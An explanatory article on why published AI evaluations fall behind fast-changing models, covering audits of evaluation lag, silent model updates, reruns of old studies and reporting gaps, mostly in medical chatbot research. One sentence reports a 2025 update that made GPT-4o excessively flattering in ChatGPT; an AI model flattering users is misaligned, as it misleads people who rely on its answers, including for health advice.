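# Living evaluations and rolling publication for fast-changing AI systems

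## Why AI evaluations go out of date and what a living evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or of what happens when people use it. Researchers usually pick a system, set it tasks, score the results and write a paper. Developers replace their systems every few months, so the finished paper often describes a system that few people still use. One response is a living evaluation, in which researchers repeat or extend the test under a stated plan as systems or evidence change, and date and keep every result. The idea has a precedent in medicine, where some teams continually update their reviews of the evidence. Working faster can make research less trustworthy, though, because several of the habits that slow it down also make it reliable.

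### The Oxford study of AI health advice

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of chatbots as a source of medical advice. The researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine a scenario was happening to them at home and say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. Some participants got help from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. A control group used any source they liked.

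The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The article came out on 9 February, four days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) had announced the retirement in January, explaining that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

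Some readers thought this made the result obsolete. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose objected that the three models were old, and Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* used his objection as its leading example. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar argument in a *New York Times* report, republished by The Star as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The spokesperson said that current models answer health questions significantly better and are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Both claims rested on OpenAI's internal data. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, the physician Vinay Prasad discussed a different *Nature Medicine* paper, published in June 2026, whose latest tests were from February. He called such results useless by the time they appear.

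Other readers still treat the Oxford trial as the best evidence on how the public uses these tools. As late as August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) relied on it as evidence about patients. Much of what went wrong in the trial had little to do with medical knowledge. The Star reported that about half the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed. One participant described severe stomach pains but left out details that pointed to gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. Bean and colleagues also found that neither multiple-choice benchmarks nor simulated patients could have predicted the failures.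 *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) makes the more general point that if a test leaves out the messiness of real use, a higher score on it need not mean better results in practice.

The trial's results support a more mixed conclusion than either side draws. The old models alone already scored 94.9% on naming the condition, so more medical knowledge could add about five points at most. The score dropped by sixty points when people conversed with the models, so a newer model would have to handle the conversation better, perhaps by asking the follow-up questions that OpenAI describes. The models alone scored only 56.3% on choosing the right action, which leaves plenty of room for a better model to help directly. The trial therefore doesn't show how well people do with GPT-5.2, but it does give good reason to doubt that a test without human users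 could show this either. Its findings on how well people do with the models and on the limits of testing without users differ in claim currency, which is how far a conclusion still has support after the systems it concerns have changed.

### Where the time goes

After collecting their data, researchers who take the ordinary route to a journal analyse the results, write a manuscript and submit it. An editor either rejects it at once or sends it to reviewers. The reviewers comment and the researchers revise, sometimes more than once. If the journal accepts the paper, it then edits and typesets it.

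Most of this time is spent waiting. A single review takes about six hours of work on average, according to *The Peer Review Process*, but total review time averages 12 to 14 weeks in medical, public health and natural science journals, and 25 weeks or more in fields such as economics. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Ramirez Torres, 2026) computed the time from submission to acceptance for 7.8 million articles and found medians of 90 to 118 days across the groups of authors it compared, with little change since 2003. Such figures count only the time at the journal that accepted the paper. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (McGargill, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a manuscript can go to only one journal or journal family at a time. Rejected authors therefore have to start over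 elsewhere. The paper puts the average wait for acceptance across disciplines at about six months. Production adds more time after acceptance. *A Collaborative Framework Toward a Transparent and Structured Pre-submission Peer Review Process* cites a systematic review in which the mean time from submission to publication ranged from 91 to 639 days across biomedical journals.

In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) describe a test from March 2024 in which 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answered 15 patient questions, first without an LLM and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Clinicians rated the assisted answers higher. The paper appeared on 5 November 2026, about 32 months after the test. Munnee and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced models already existed in 2024, but they chose ChatGPT-3.5 because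 it was among the versions most widely available to the public. The evaluation was therefore already behind the newest models when testing began.

Models are released on a much shorter cycle. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, a comparison of chatbot advice about a childhood chest deformity, covered five models from five developers. The oldest was released on 24 April 2026 and the newest on 24 July, a shorter span than a typical biomedical paper spends between submission and acceptance. The mismatch is worse for clinical trials. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, estimate that a new model family supersedes the old one every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. At those rates, one to four generations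 pass during a single trial. In their medical sample, the average evaluation lag (the time from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's publication) had reached about eighteen months by mid-2026.

### What changes when "the AI" changes

An evaluation can go out of date because the model changes, its surroundings change, or a rival model overtakes it. Each cause needs a different fix.

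A product name such as ChatGPT can cover many builds of a model over time. A snapshot is one fixed, dated build. While a developer keeps serving the same snapshot, a test of it still describes the model people get. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says current safety testing relies on evaluations holding until the next update. Outsiders often cannot tell when a model is updated. For *Large language models for late-life depression*, researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao through their consumer apps, none of which displayed a snapshot identifier. The team could record only the model name on the screen, and it set in advance a cut-off of 1 July 2026 for new versions.

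Configuration means everything besides the model that affects a result: the prompt, the tools, the reasoning and sampling settings, and the surrounding software. The same model can pass or fail depending on its configuration. An earlier *Nature Medicine* paper reported that ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product for consumers, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, suspected the exam-like prompt, which demanded a letter from A to D and discouraged clarifying questions. They ran one asthma case 25 times per model in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 gave the right level of urgency in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models from Anthropic scored 25 in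 both formats. The asthma case was extreme. Across all 17 of the team's scenarios, switching from exam-style prompts to patient-style messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. The team tested the models through developer interfaces because the consumer product was unavailable in their region, so the results do not show how ChatGPT Health itself behaves.

Evaluations also go out of date when the frontier moves. A frontier model is the most capable one publicly available at a given date. *Frontier Lag* (2026) identifies it as the top scorer on an index that combines many benchmarks. When a competitor releases something better, any claim that "the best available model scores X" becomes false, even though the earlier scores are still correct. The comparison that Prasad mocked had this weakness. A finding that Gemini came first in February is little help in choosing a product in June,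 even if Gemini has not changed since.

### More evidence on one system, or evidence on a new one

Keeping an evaluation current can therefore mean two quite different jobs, and the word "update" hides the difference.

Suppose 400 people use a chatbot and 34% of them name the right condition. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, extends about 4.6 percentage points either side. If the researchers recruit 1,200 more people and give them the same snapshot in the same configuration, they can pool the old and new data because both measure the same rate, and the margin shrinks to about 2.3 points. But suppose the 1,200 new people use a successor model instead. If the true rates are 34% for the old model and 50% for the new one, pooling gives about 46%, which is not the rate for either model. The successor needs its own estimate, and the old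 result stays on record beside it with its date.

A model's successor won't necessarily do better, either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same test, with 112 responses from each. GPT-4o scored 42.0% and GPT-5 scored 45.5%, and their confidence intervals mostly overlap. This result is consistent with no improvement, though a test of this size could also miss a real one.

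Sometimes a claim is about models in general, so a new model adds to the old evidence. Fraile Navarro and colleagues studied whether test format mattered across models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant after they had collected their main data, so they tested it too and labelled the addition exploratory. They reported both the original average effect for five models, 6.4 percentage points, and the new average for six, 6.8 points.

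Gathering more evidence on an old snapshot also depends on having access to it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model available to programmers. A team could still have tested the model, but not the product that the public had used.

Living evaluation covers both jobs, as long as the authors say which one they are doing. Many living evaluation plans include an update trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts a new round, such as the release of a new model by a named developer. Rolling publication is a separate practice in which authors publish a work in successive dated versions instead of once in final form. The two work well together, but either can be done alone. A team might rerun its test every quarter and write a conventional paper each time, or it might issue five versions of a paper without collecting any new data.

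### What slow research protects against

Chance produces false findings even when everyone is honest. A type I error is the conclusion that there is an effect or difference when there is none. If two chatbots are equally good, an average of one in twenty comparisons between them will still show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold.

P-hacking makes such errors much more common. It means trying several analyses, samples or stopping points and reporting those that give the wanted result. A team that compares the same two equal chatbots on ten unrelated illnesses has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. If the paper mentions only the illness that showed a difference, readers cannot know about the other nine.

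Preregistration is the usual defence. Researchers file a public, time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they know the results. If the plan lists gallstones as the main test and the paper reports only migraine, anyone can see the switch. Bean and colleagues preregistered their trial.

In peer review, other specialists read a manuscript before a journal accepts it, and they may ask for changes or advise rejection. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the people scoring the answers knew which participants had used a chatbot, and ask for the answers to be scored again by someone who doesn't know. But McGargill and colleagues say that reviews vary in depth and that reviewers sometimes miss critical flaws. The ChatGPT Health study, for instance, passed peer review at a leading journal despite its exam-style prompt.

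These safeguards make findings less current. A plan that names its model in advance ties the researchers to that model, but if they can switch models freely, they can keep switching until they get the result they want. Review adds months, but skipping it leaves the public with faster information from a less independent source, as when OpenAI responded to the Oxford trial with internal figures. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies, which is a reason to want outside studies even when they arrive late.

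Bin Tareaf and colleagues agree that rigour and currency are in tension, but they mainly blame researchers' choice of model for out-of-date evaluations. In their data, randomised trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 such trials, so they could have missed a real delay. They suggest registering a protocol that fixes the scenarios, the scoring and the rule for choosing a model, but not the model itself. Researchers would then use the newest model that satisfies the rule.

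## How far published studies lag behind current AI systems

Three audits from 2026 measured how far published evaluations trail the systems people can use. One found a median gap of about ten points on a scale of AI capability, another a mean lag of about eighteen months, and the third a median model age of about nine months. The figures differ largely because the audits measured different things.

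Suppose a team tests GPT-4o in January 2025 and publishes the results in January 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the study is 20 months behind, counting from the model's release. Counting from the newest release in the same model family, GPT-4.1 in spring 2025, it is only about nine months behind. A third option is to compare GPT-4o with the best model available when the team ran the test. That comparison measures only how good a model the team chose and ignores the year between testing and publication.

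### The Epoch Capabilities Index

David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor took the third approach in *Frontier Lag*, so they needed a way to compare models that had been tested on different benchmarks. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The benchmarks used for old models are now trivial for new ones, which are tested on benchmarks that the old models never took. But some models have taken several benchmarks, and their results show how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers.

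Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When capability equals difficulty, the model's expected score on the benchmark is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161, ProPakistani reported.

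A ten-point difference on Epoch AI's index can correspond to a large or very small difference in benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper ARC-AGI. But by the same formula, models at 110 and 120 would both score below 1% on ARC-AGI. Readers therefore can't use a gap on the index to work out how wrong an old result is on a particular medical or legal task. As a rough guide, Epoch AI observed when it launched the index that five points went with a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans.

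Some critics doubt the scale's spacing. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the statistical model determines the intervals and equal steps needn't be equal increases in ability. Epoch AI itself warns that highly specialised models may score low and that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. The order of the models seems more reliable than the spacing. Across 53 models, Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.93 between the index and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

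### Distance from the best available model

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and found 112,303 candidate papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers reporting tests of a named model. For 12,668 of these, they could subtract the ECI score of the most capable model tested from that of the best model available at the time of the test.

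The median gap between the models tested in papers and the frontier model was 10.45 points, and the middle half of papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72 points. About 17% of papers tested the frontier model itself and so had no gap. The frontier rose by roughly 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap also widened by 4.07 points a year, so the models in published papers were improving at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace.

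These figures depend on a guess about when each test took place, because only 18.4% of the full texts the pair could analyse gave a date. For the rest, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a delay of a year. An earlier test date shrinks the gap because the best model available was weaker then.

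Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and had a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three and a half months of progress. Researchers who record their dates may also choose newer models, or the usual delay between testing and publication may be longer than the 180 days assumed for the main figure, which would make that figure too high. A delay of a year would nearly close the difference between the two figures, but it can't be the norm, because 5,359 of the papers tested a model that was less than a year old at publication. The 746 papers are therefore probably unusual. Their figure is based on more reliable dates, but the main figure covers far more of the literature.

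More uncertainty comes from the 1,897 papers whose main model was "ChatGPT" with no version given. The pair counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead assumed the best OpenAI model that ChatGPT offered on the test date, the overall median fell to 2.21 points. Dropping every paper with an unversioned "ChatGPT" gave a median of 7.49. They also checked 189 of these papers whose full text named a specific OpenAI model. The GPT-3.5 Turbo assumption overstated the gap in 119 of them and understated it in none, but substituting the correct models left the overall median at 10.45. The literature trails the frontier under all of these assumptions, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

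Gringras and Salahshoor split the problem into three parts. Temporal lag means testing a model after a better one has come out. Tier lag means testing a cheaper or weaker model when its developer offered a stronger one from about the same time, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Missing configuration means not reporting the settings.

The median tier lag was 12.63 points across the 4,014 papers where it could be measured. These included only papers where a stronger sibling existed, so the gap had to be positive. Of these papers, 2,588 involved the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the dataset placed exactly 90 days apart, just inside the limit for siblings. Correcting GPT-4's release date by one day removed that pair and lowered the median to 8.54. The result gives a sense of how far a weaker tier falls behind a stronger one, but little evidence of how often researchers choose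 the weaker one needlessly.

Missing configuration details are easier to establish. Some models have a setting, called reasoning mode, that lets them work through a problem at length before answering. Of 1,044 abstracts about such models, 2.2% stated whether it was on, compared with 21.2% of full texts. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts reported every setting that applied. These omissions don't add points to the measured gap, so a paper that tested the frontier model with reasoning switched off would still have a gap of zero.

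### Time since release

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured lag in calendar time and only in medicine. They searched the titles and abstracts of 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for model names. About half, 5,775, named a model that the team could date. They measured lag from the newest release in that model's family at the time of publication. This can make the lag look shorter, since a paper about the original GPT-4 from 2023 is counted as if it were about GPT-4.1 if it was published after GPT-4.1's release. Mean lag still rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

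Once a developer stops updating a model family, every quarter that passes adds a quarter to the lag of any new study of it. The team calculated that if researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023, mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. This rate is below one because developers kept updating some of those families. The observed rate was 0.329, or 44% of that. Researchers avoided the other 56% of the expected growth (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%) by moving to newer models.

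The team's matching rule assigns the word "ChatGPT" to GPT-3.5, a family with no release after early 2023 in their table. A study from spring 2026 whose abstract mentions only "ChatGPT" therefore gets a lag of 13 quarters, even if it used GPT-5.2. As published, the rule also appears to treat "ChatGPT-4" as GPT-3.5 unless the abstract separately mentions "GPT-4". The 2,070 records that name GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT have a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Many of the studies in the first group surely used GPT-3.5, but any that used a newer model raised the average lag.

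Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured model age as the number of days from the release of the newest model in a study to the study's appearance. Across 40 records from the year to July 2026, the median age was 281 days, with a range of 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints (papers posted publicly without waiting for peer review). The remaining record was a laboratory report. In 35 of the 40 records, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor.

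Iacono picked these records by hand to cover a wide range of tasks and outlets, using suggestions from ChatGPT but no fixed search, and coded them alone. Three of the preprints went online on 15 July 2026 with models that were 455 to 722 days old, so a recent paper doesn't necessarily contain recent evidence. A purposive sample like this can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Another 40 records might have had a quite different median, and a confidence interval wouldn't help because the records were not a random draw. Iacono published the coding for every record, so readers can check each case.

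The difference between journals and preprints has broader support. In Frontier Lag, the median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles, compared with 2.91 for arXiv preprints. In the PubMed data, the median preprint tested a model that was one quarter old. Journal publication may not explain the whole difference, though, because preprints are more common in computer science, where researchers may have easier access to new models.

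### Why randomised trials lag

Randomised trials were among the most dated studies in the PubMed data. The median trial tested a 21-month-old model. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials were 4.62 quarters (about 14 months) further behind than other empirical studies. Trials take a long time, but the team attributes the lag mainly to the choice of model.

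Of the 58 trials with a measurable lag, 36 tested model families that the team calls discontinued, meaning they had received no release since the end of 2023. The other 22 tested families still in development and were only 0.02 quarters behind other studies of such families. If slowness explained the lag, those 22 trials should have lagged as well.

But the split can hide the effect of delay. Suppose two teams start trials of GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it is new. One publishes that summer, with a lag of two quarters, and the other in spring 2025, with a lag of nine. Both chose the same model at the same time, so the seven-quarter difference comes entirely from delay. GPT-3.5 is now a discontinued family, so the comparison among current families excludes both trials, and the slow trial's extra quarters look like the result of choosing an old model.

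The team's method can also hide delays among the 22 remaining trials, 11 of which named GPT-4. If one of those 11 had used the original GPT-4 in spring 2023 and been published in summer 2025, its model would have been more than two years old at publication. The method would count from the release of GPT-4.1 and give a lag of one quarter, the same as for a quick study of GPT-4.1 published that summer. This may be why the estimated difference has such a narrow confidence interval, from −0.50 to 0.55 quarters, despite the small number of trials.

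Vague abstracts could distort the comparison further, because a trial of a model identified only as "ChatGPT" counts as a trial of a discontinued model, whichever model its participants used. Only half of the trials gave a version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract, compared with 83.4% of studies that compared models.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that slowness may play some part, but the choice of model clearly matters too. The Lagos study of health workers, though not a randomised trial, shows how the two can combine. When testing began, the model family it used had not had a release for about a year, and the paper took another 32 months to appear. Roughly a quarter of the total lag therefore came from the choice of model and three-quarters from the wait, but the PubMed method would have recorded only that the model was discontinued. Settling the dispute would require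 the same breakdown for many trials. That breakdown depends on knowing when each test took place, and only 28% of the medical papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave a test date.

The remedy depends on the cause of the lag. If the main cause is that researchers choose older models, they could fix much of the problem by starting with newer ones. If the main cause is delay, they would need faster trials, or designs that let a trial change models partway through.

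### Whether old conclusions hold on newer models

Even a precise measure of lag wouldn't show that an old conclusion is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor concede this about their own audit: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would have tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference (an estimate of −0.29 points, with a confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20). So they found no sign that negative findings come mainly from outdated models, although some individual findings may.

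A more direct check is to rerun an old evaluation on a newer model. None of the three audits did this for the studies it covered, and Iacono found that only three of 40 records had clearly done so themselves.

When researchers and developers have tested the successors of previously studied models, scores have sometimes changed enough to reverse a conclusion. Iacono cites OpenAI's results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, where GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. The conclusion that the model fails on most of these bugs was therefore true of GPT-4o but not of GPT-5. The software around the models had also changed, so the newer model may not account for the whole gain.

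Newer models aren't always better. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of several models on how well their judgments of search result relevance matched existing labels. With one of the prompts, Google's Gemini Flash matched the labels exactly 42.7% of the time in version 2.5 and 48.3% in version 3.6, then got worse in versions 3.7 and 3.8. Across model families, there was no consistent evidence that later versions were better. Similarly, GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4o in the psychiatric triage test.

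A rerun is most informative when researchers first repeat the original test unchanged. *CARE-MH* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating mental-health chatbots, did this with an older benchmark. With the original GPT-4o as the grader and the same chatbots, the results were nearly identical to the old ones. With newer chatbots, many scores changed substantially. In a separate test, newer GPT and Gemini graders consistently scored the same replies lower than their predecessors had, so those drops came from the graders.

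When a new version of a model is released, part of a published finding can still hold while another part no longer does. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had AI models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The share of papers that the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points for Gemini. But on a set of 57 papers, the percentile rankings from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73. Someone who had used the older model could therefore still rely on much of its ranking of the papers, but not on its judgment of how many deserved acceptance.

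Researchers also cannot correct old results with a standard adjustment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) preregistered a test of the common belief that newer AI judges are harsher. They had three pairs of older and newer models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient. The newer Gemma model may have been stricter, but the evidence was weak. The newer Mistral model was more lenient on average, and it also changed the ranking, replacing 59% of the proposals in the top 30%.

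Some conclusions have held up. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports a repeat of an earlier study of how to prompt models to write code, with results broadly consistent with the original, including the order of the strongest and weakest models. But the best performer was GPT-4o, so this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' finding about test format also held when one newer model was added.

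These reruns suggest that absolute scores and pass marks are the least trustworthy results in an old study. Comparisons and rankings sometimes hold up longer, but Zhang and Yang's Mistral result shows that they need checking too. Most of the reruns used models as graders or coders. Unlike the Oxford trial, none had people use a chatbot, so they can't show whether findings about users last longer than findings about models.

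An old conclusion can also fail for reasons unrelated to new models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examines seven claims and assumptions from its researchers' own evaluation and finds only one still strongly supported. The researchers found every failure in data they already had. If they had rerun the evaluation on a newer model, they might have wrongly attributed the failures to the change of model.

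A study can be rerun properly only for a limited time. When the same researchers checked in August 2026, they could no longer query ten of the fifteen models that their study named. Poor records also make studies hard to rerun. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 studies that had used OpenAI's services and judged only five fit to reproduce. The planned shutdown of three GPT snapshots prompted *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which revisits an earlier study. That study had found that GPT-4 caught most security flaws in blockchain programs but raised many false alarms. The team planned to repeat the original test with the same prompt, data and measures before trying other model families. Without that repeat, a different result on a new model could mean only that the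 original result had never been reliable.

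## Reporting which system was tested and when a claim expires

Researchers can rerun an old test properly only if they know which snapshot and configuration the original team used. Authors need to record both and make clear which parts of their conclusions depend on either one.

### Why a product name does not identify a system

Programmers request a model by name, and many of these names are floating labels, which the developer can point at a new snapshot at any time. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered the label "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the label had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A researcher who ran the same code every month during that period would have tested several different models.

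DeepSeek at least announced those changes. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that affects what users experience but that the provider doesn't disclose. The model may stay the same while the company revises its hidden instructions, safety filters or search tools. Some products also route requests between models. Iacono gives the example of Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic reported that requests that set off its safeguards could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A study of sensitive medical questions might therefore mix answers from two models under one name.

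Consumer chatbots are the hardest systems to identify by version. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that offered both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed which model snapshot the chatbot was using. A model can behave differently in the chatbot than through the API. In 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in ChatGPT, but *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that the API version never had the problem.

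Hosts also retire snapshots, though not all at the same time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September. A second host can give researchers more time for a rerun, but it may add its own content filter or store the model's weights at lower precision, and either can change the answers.

Naming an exact snapshot helps, but researchers still have to trust the provider. All nine model developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered dated or versioned names. Only five documented a name that stays fixed, and only two published a list of which snapshot each floating label points to. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the company's published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible, since Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with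 a code computed from its contents, which lets a researcher confirm later that the build is identical.

### Measured changes under one name

The best-known case dates from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. Zhang (2026) recounts in *Same Name, Moving Target* that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. OpenAI had given the two snapshots different dated names, so readers could have told which one a paper tested if it gave the dated name instead of just "GPT-4".

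A model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed. In the same study, a single version gave different answers to repeated questions 2.8% or 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Researchers need a baseline like this before they can attribute a difference to a change in the model. The same paper describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one floating label, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

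Weaker evidence suggests that a supposedly fixed snapshot can change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o throughout. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain this. But they had no direct evidence of what OpenAI was serving, and a fault in the test software could also have produced the zeros.

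Monitoring a service continuously gives better evidence than comparing two dates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where programmers can query a particular model. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the team compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the usual range.

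They found 37 suspected changes, at 29 of the endpoints. None was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the same GPT-4o snapshot that later came under suspicion. The method works only on endpoints that return probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace did. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the team asked about some earlier changes, two companies declined to give details. One of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

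### Whether closed models are suitable for research

A closed model is one that people can use only through its provider. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that such models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or explains language models. Their most basic objection is that the provider can change or withdraw the model, so a finding reliably applies only to the time of the test. Researchers also can't separate the model from the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it, and they often can't see the probabilities behind an answer, which they need to measure the model's confidence.

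The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so researchers can keep a copy and run exactly the same model years later. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend open-weight models wherever the research question allows.

One objection to testing only open models is that hundreds of millions of people use closed products. Michaelov and colleagues accept this, and say that researchers who study AI's effects on people should generally test the systems those people use and explain why. They also accept the use of closed models to prove that a task is possible, since one checkable success is enough. The choice of model depends on the research question. Testing an open model can support a lasting finding about how prompts affect answers, but it can't show how well ChatGPT advises patients.

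Renting access to open-weight models from hosting companies does not solve the problem of changing versions, although Michaelov and colleagues suggest it does for researchers without powerful computers. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes more often at the seven providers of open-weight models, with 34 in 31.5 years of combined tracking, than at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which together had three in 11.3 years. The weights are fixed only if researchers run their own copy or use a host that lets them verify the build.

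### How often studies report the essentials

Two audits found that papers rarely give readers the details they need. Ko and colleagues (2025) used MI-CLEAR-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies of LLMs, to check 159 medical papers published in top-decile journals between November 2022 and June 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor summarise those results in *Frontier Lag* and add their own figures from about 4,760 full texts in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields.

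| Detail | Ko and colleagues | Frontier Lag, full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% | no figure |
| Date of testing | 50.9% | 18.4% |
| Prompt | 49.1% (exact wording) | 71.9% (general strategy) |
| Web access or tools | 6.3% (web access) | 5.6% (tools, where the model could use them) |
| Reasoning mode | no figure | 21.2% (where the model had one) |

The largest disagreement is over test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the choice of journals as a reason, since they sampled a mix while Ko and colleagues looked only at leading ones. The mix of fields also explains some of the gap, since only 5% of the coding papers in Gringras and Salahshoor's sample gave a test date, a much smaller share than in medicine. They also did not count dates from which the time of testing could only be inferred, such as the submission date, so a more lenient reader would get a higher figure.

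The 96.9% for model version is less reassuring than it looks, because "GPT-4" can count as a version without identifying a snapshot. Iacono applied a stricter test to 40 recent records and found a dated snapshot or something equally precise in only seven. The share of full texts in *Frontier Lag* that gave every applicable setting rose from only 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, but the reporting of test dates showed no clear trend.

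Developers document their own results poorly too. IBM's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a shared database of benchmark results. The database's organisers found that developers named the platform serving their model 2% of the time and reported the temperature setting, which controls randomness, less than 25% of the time.

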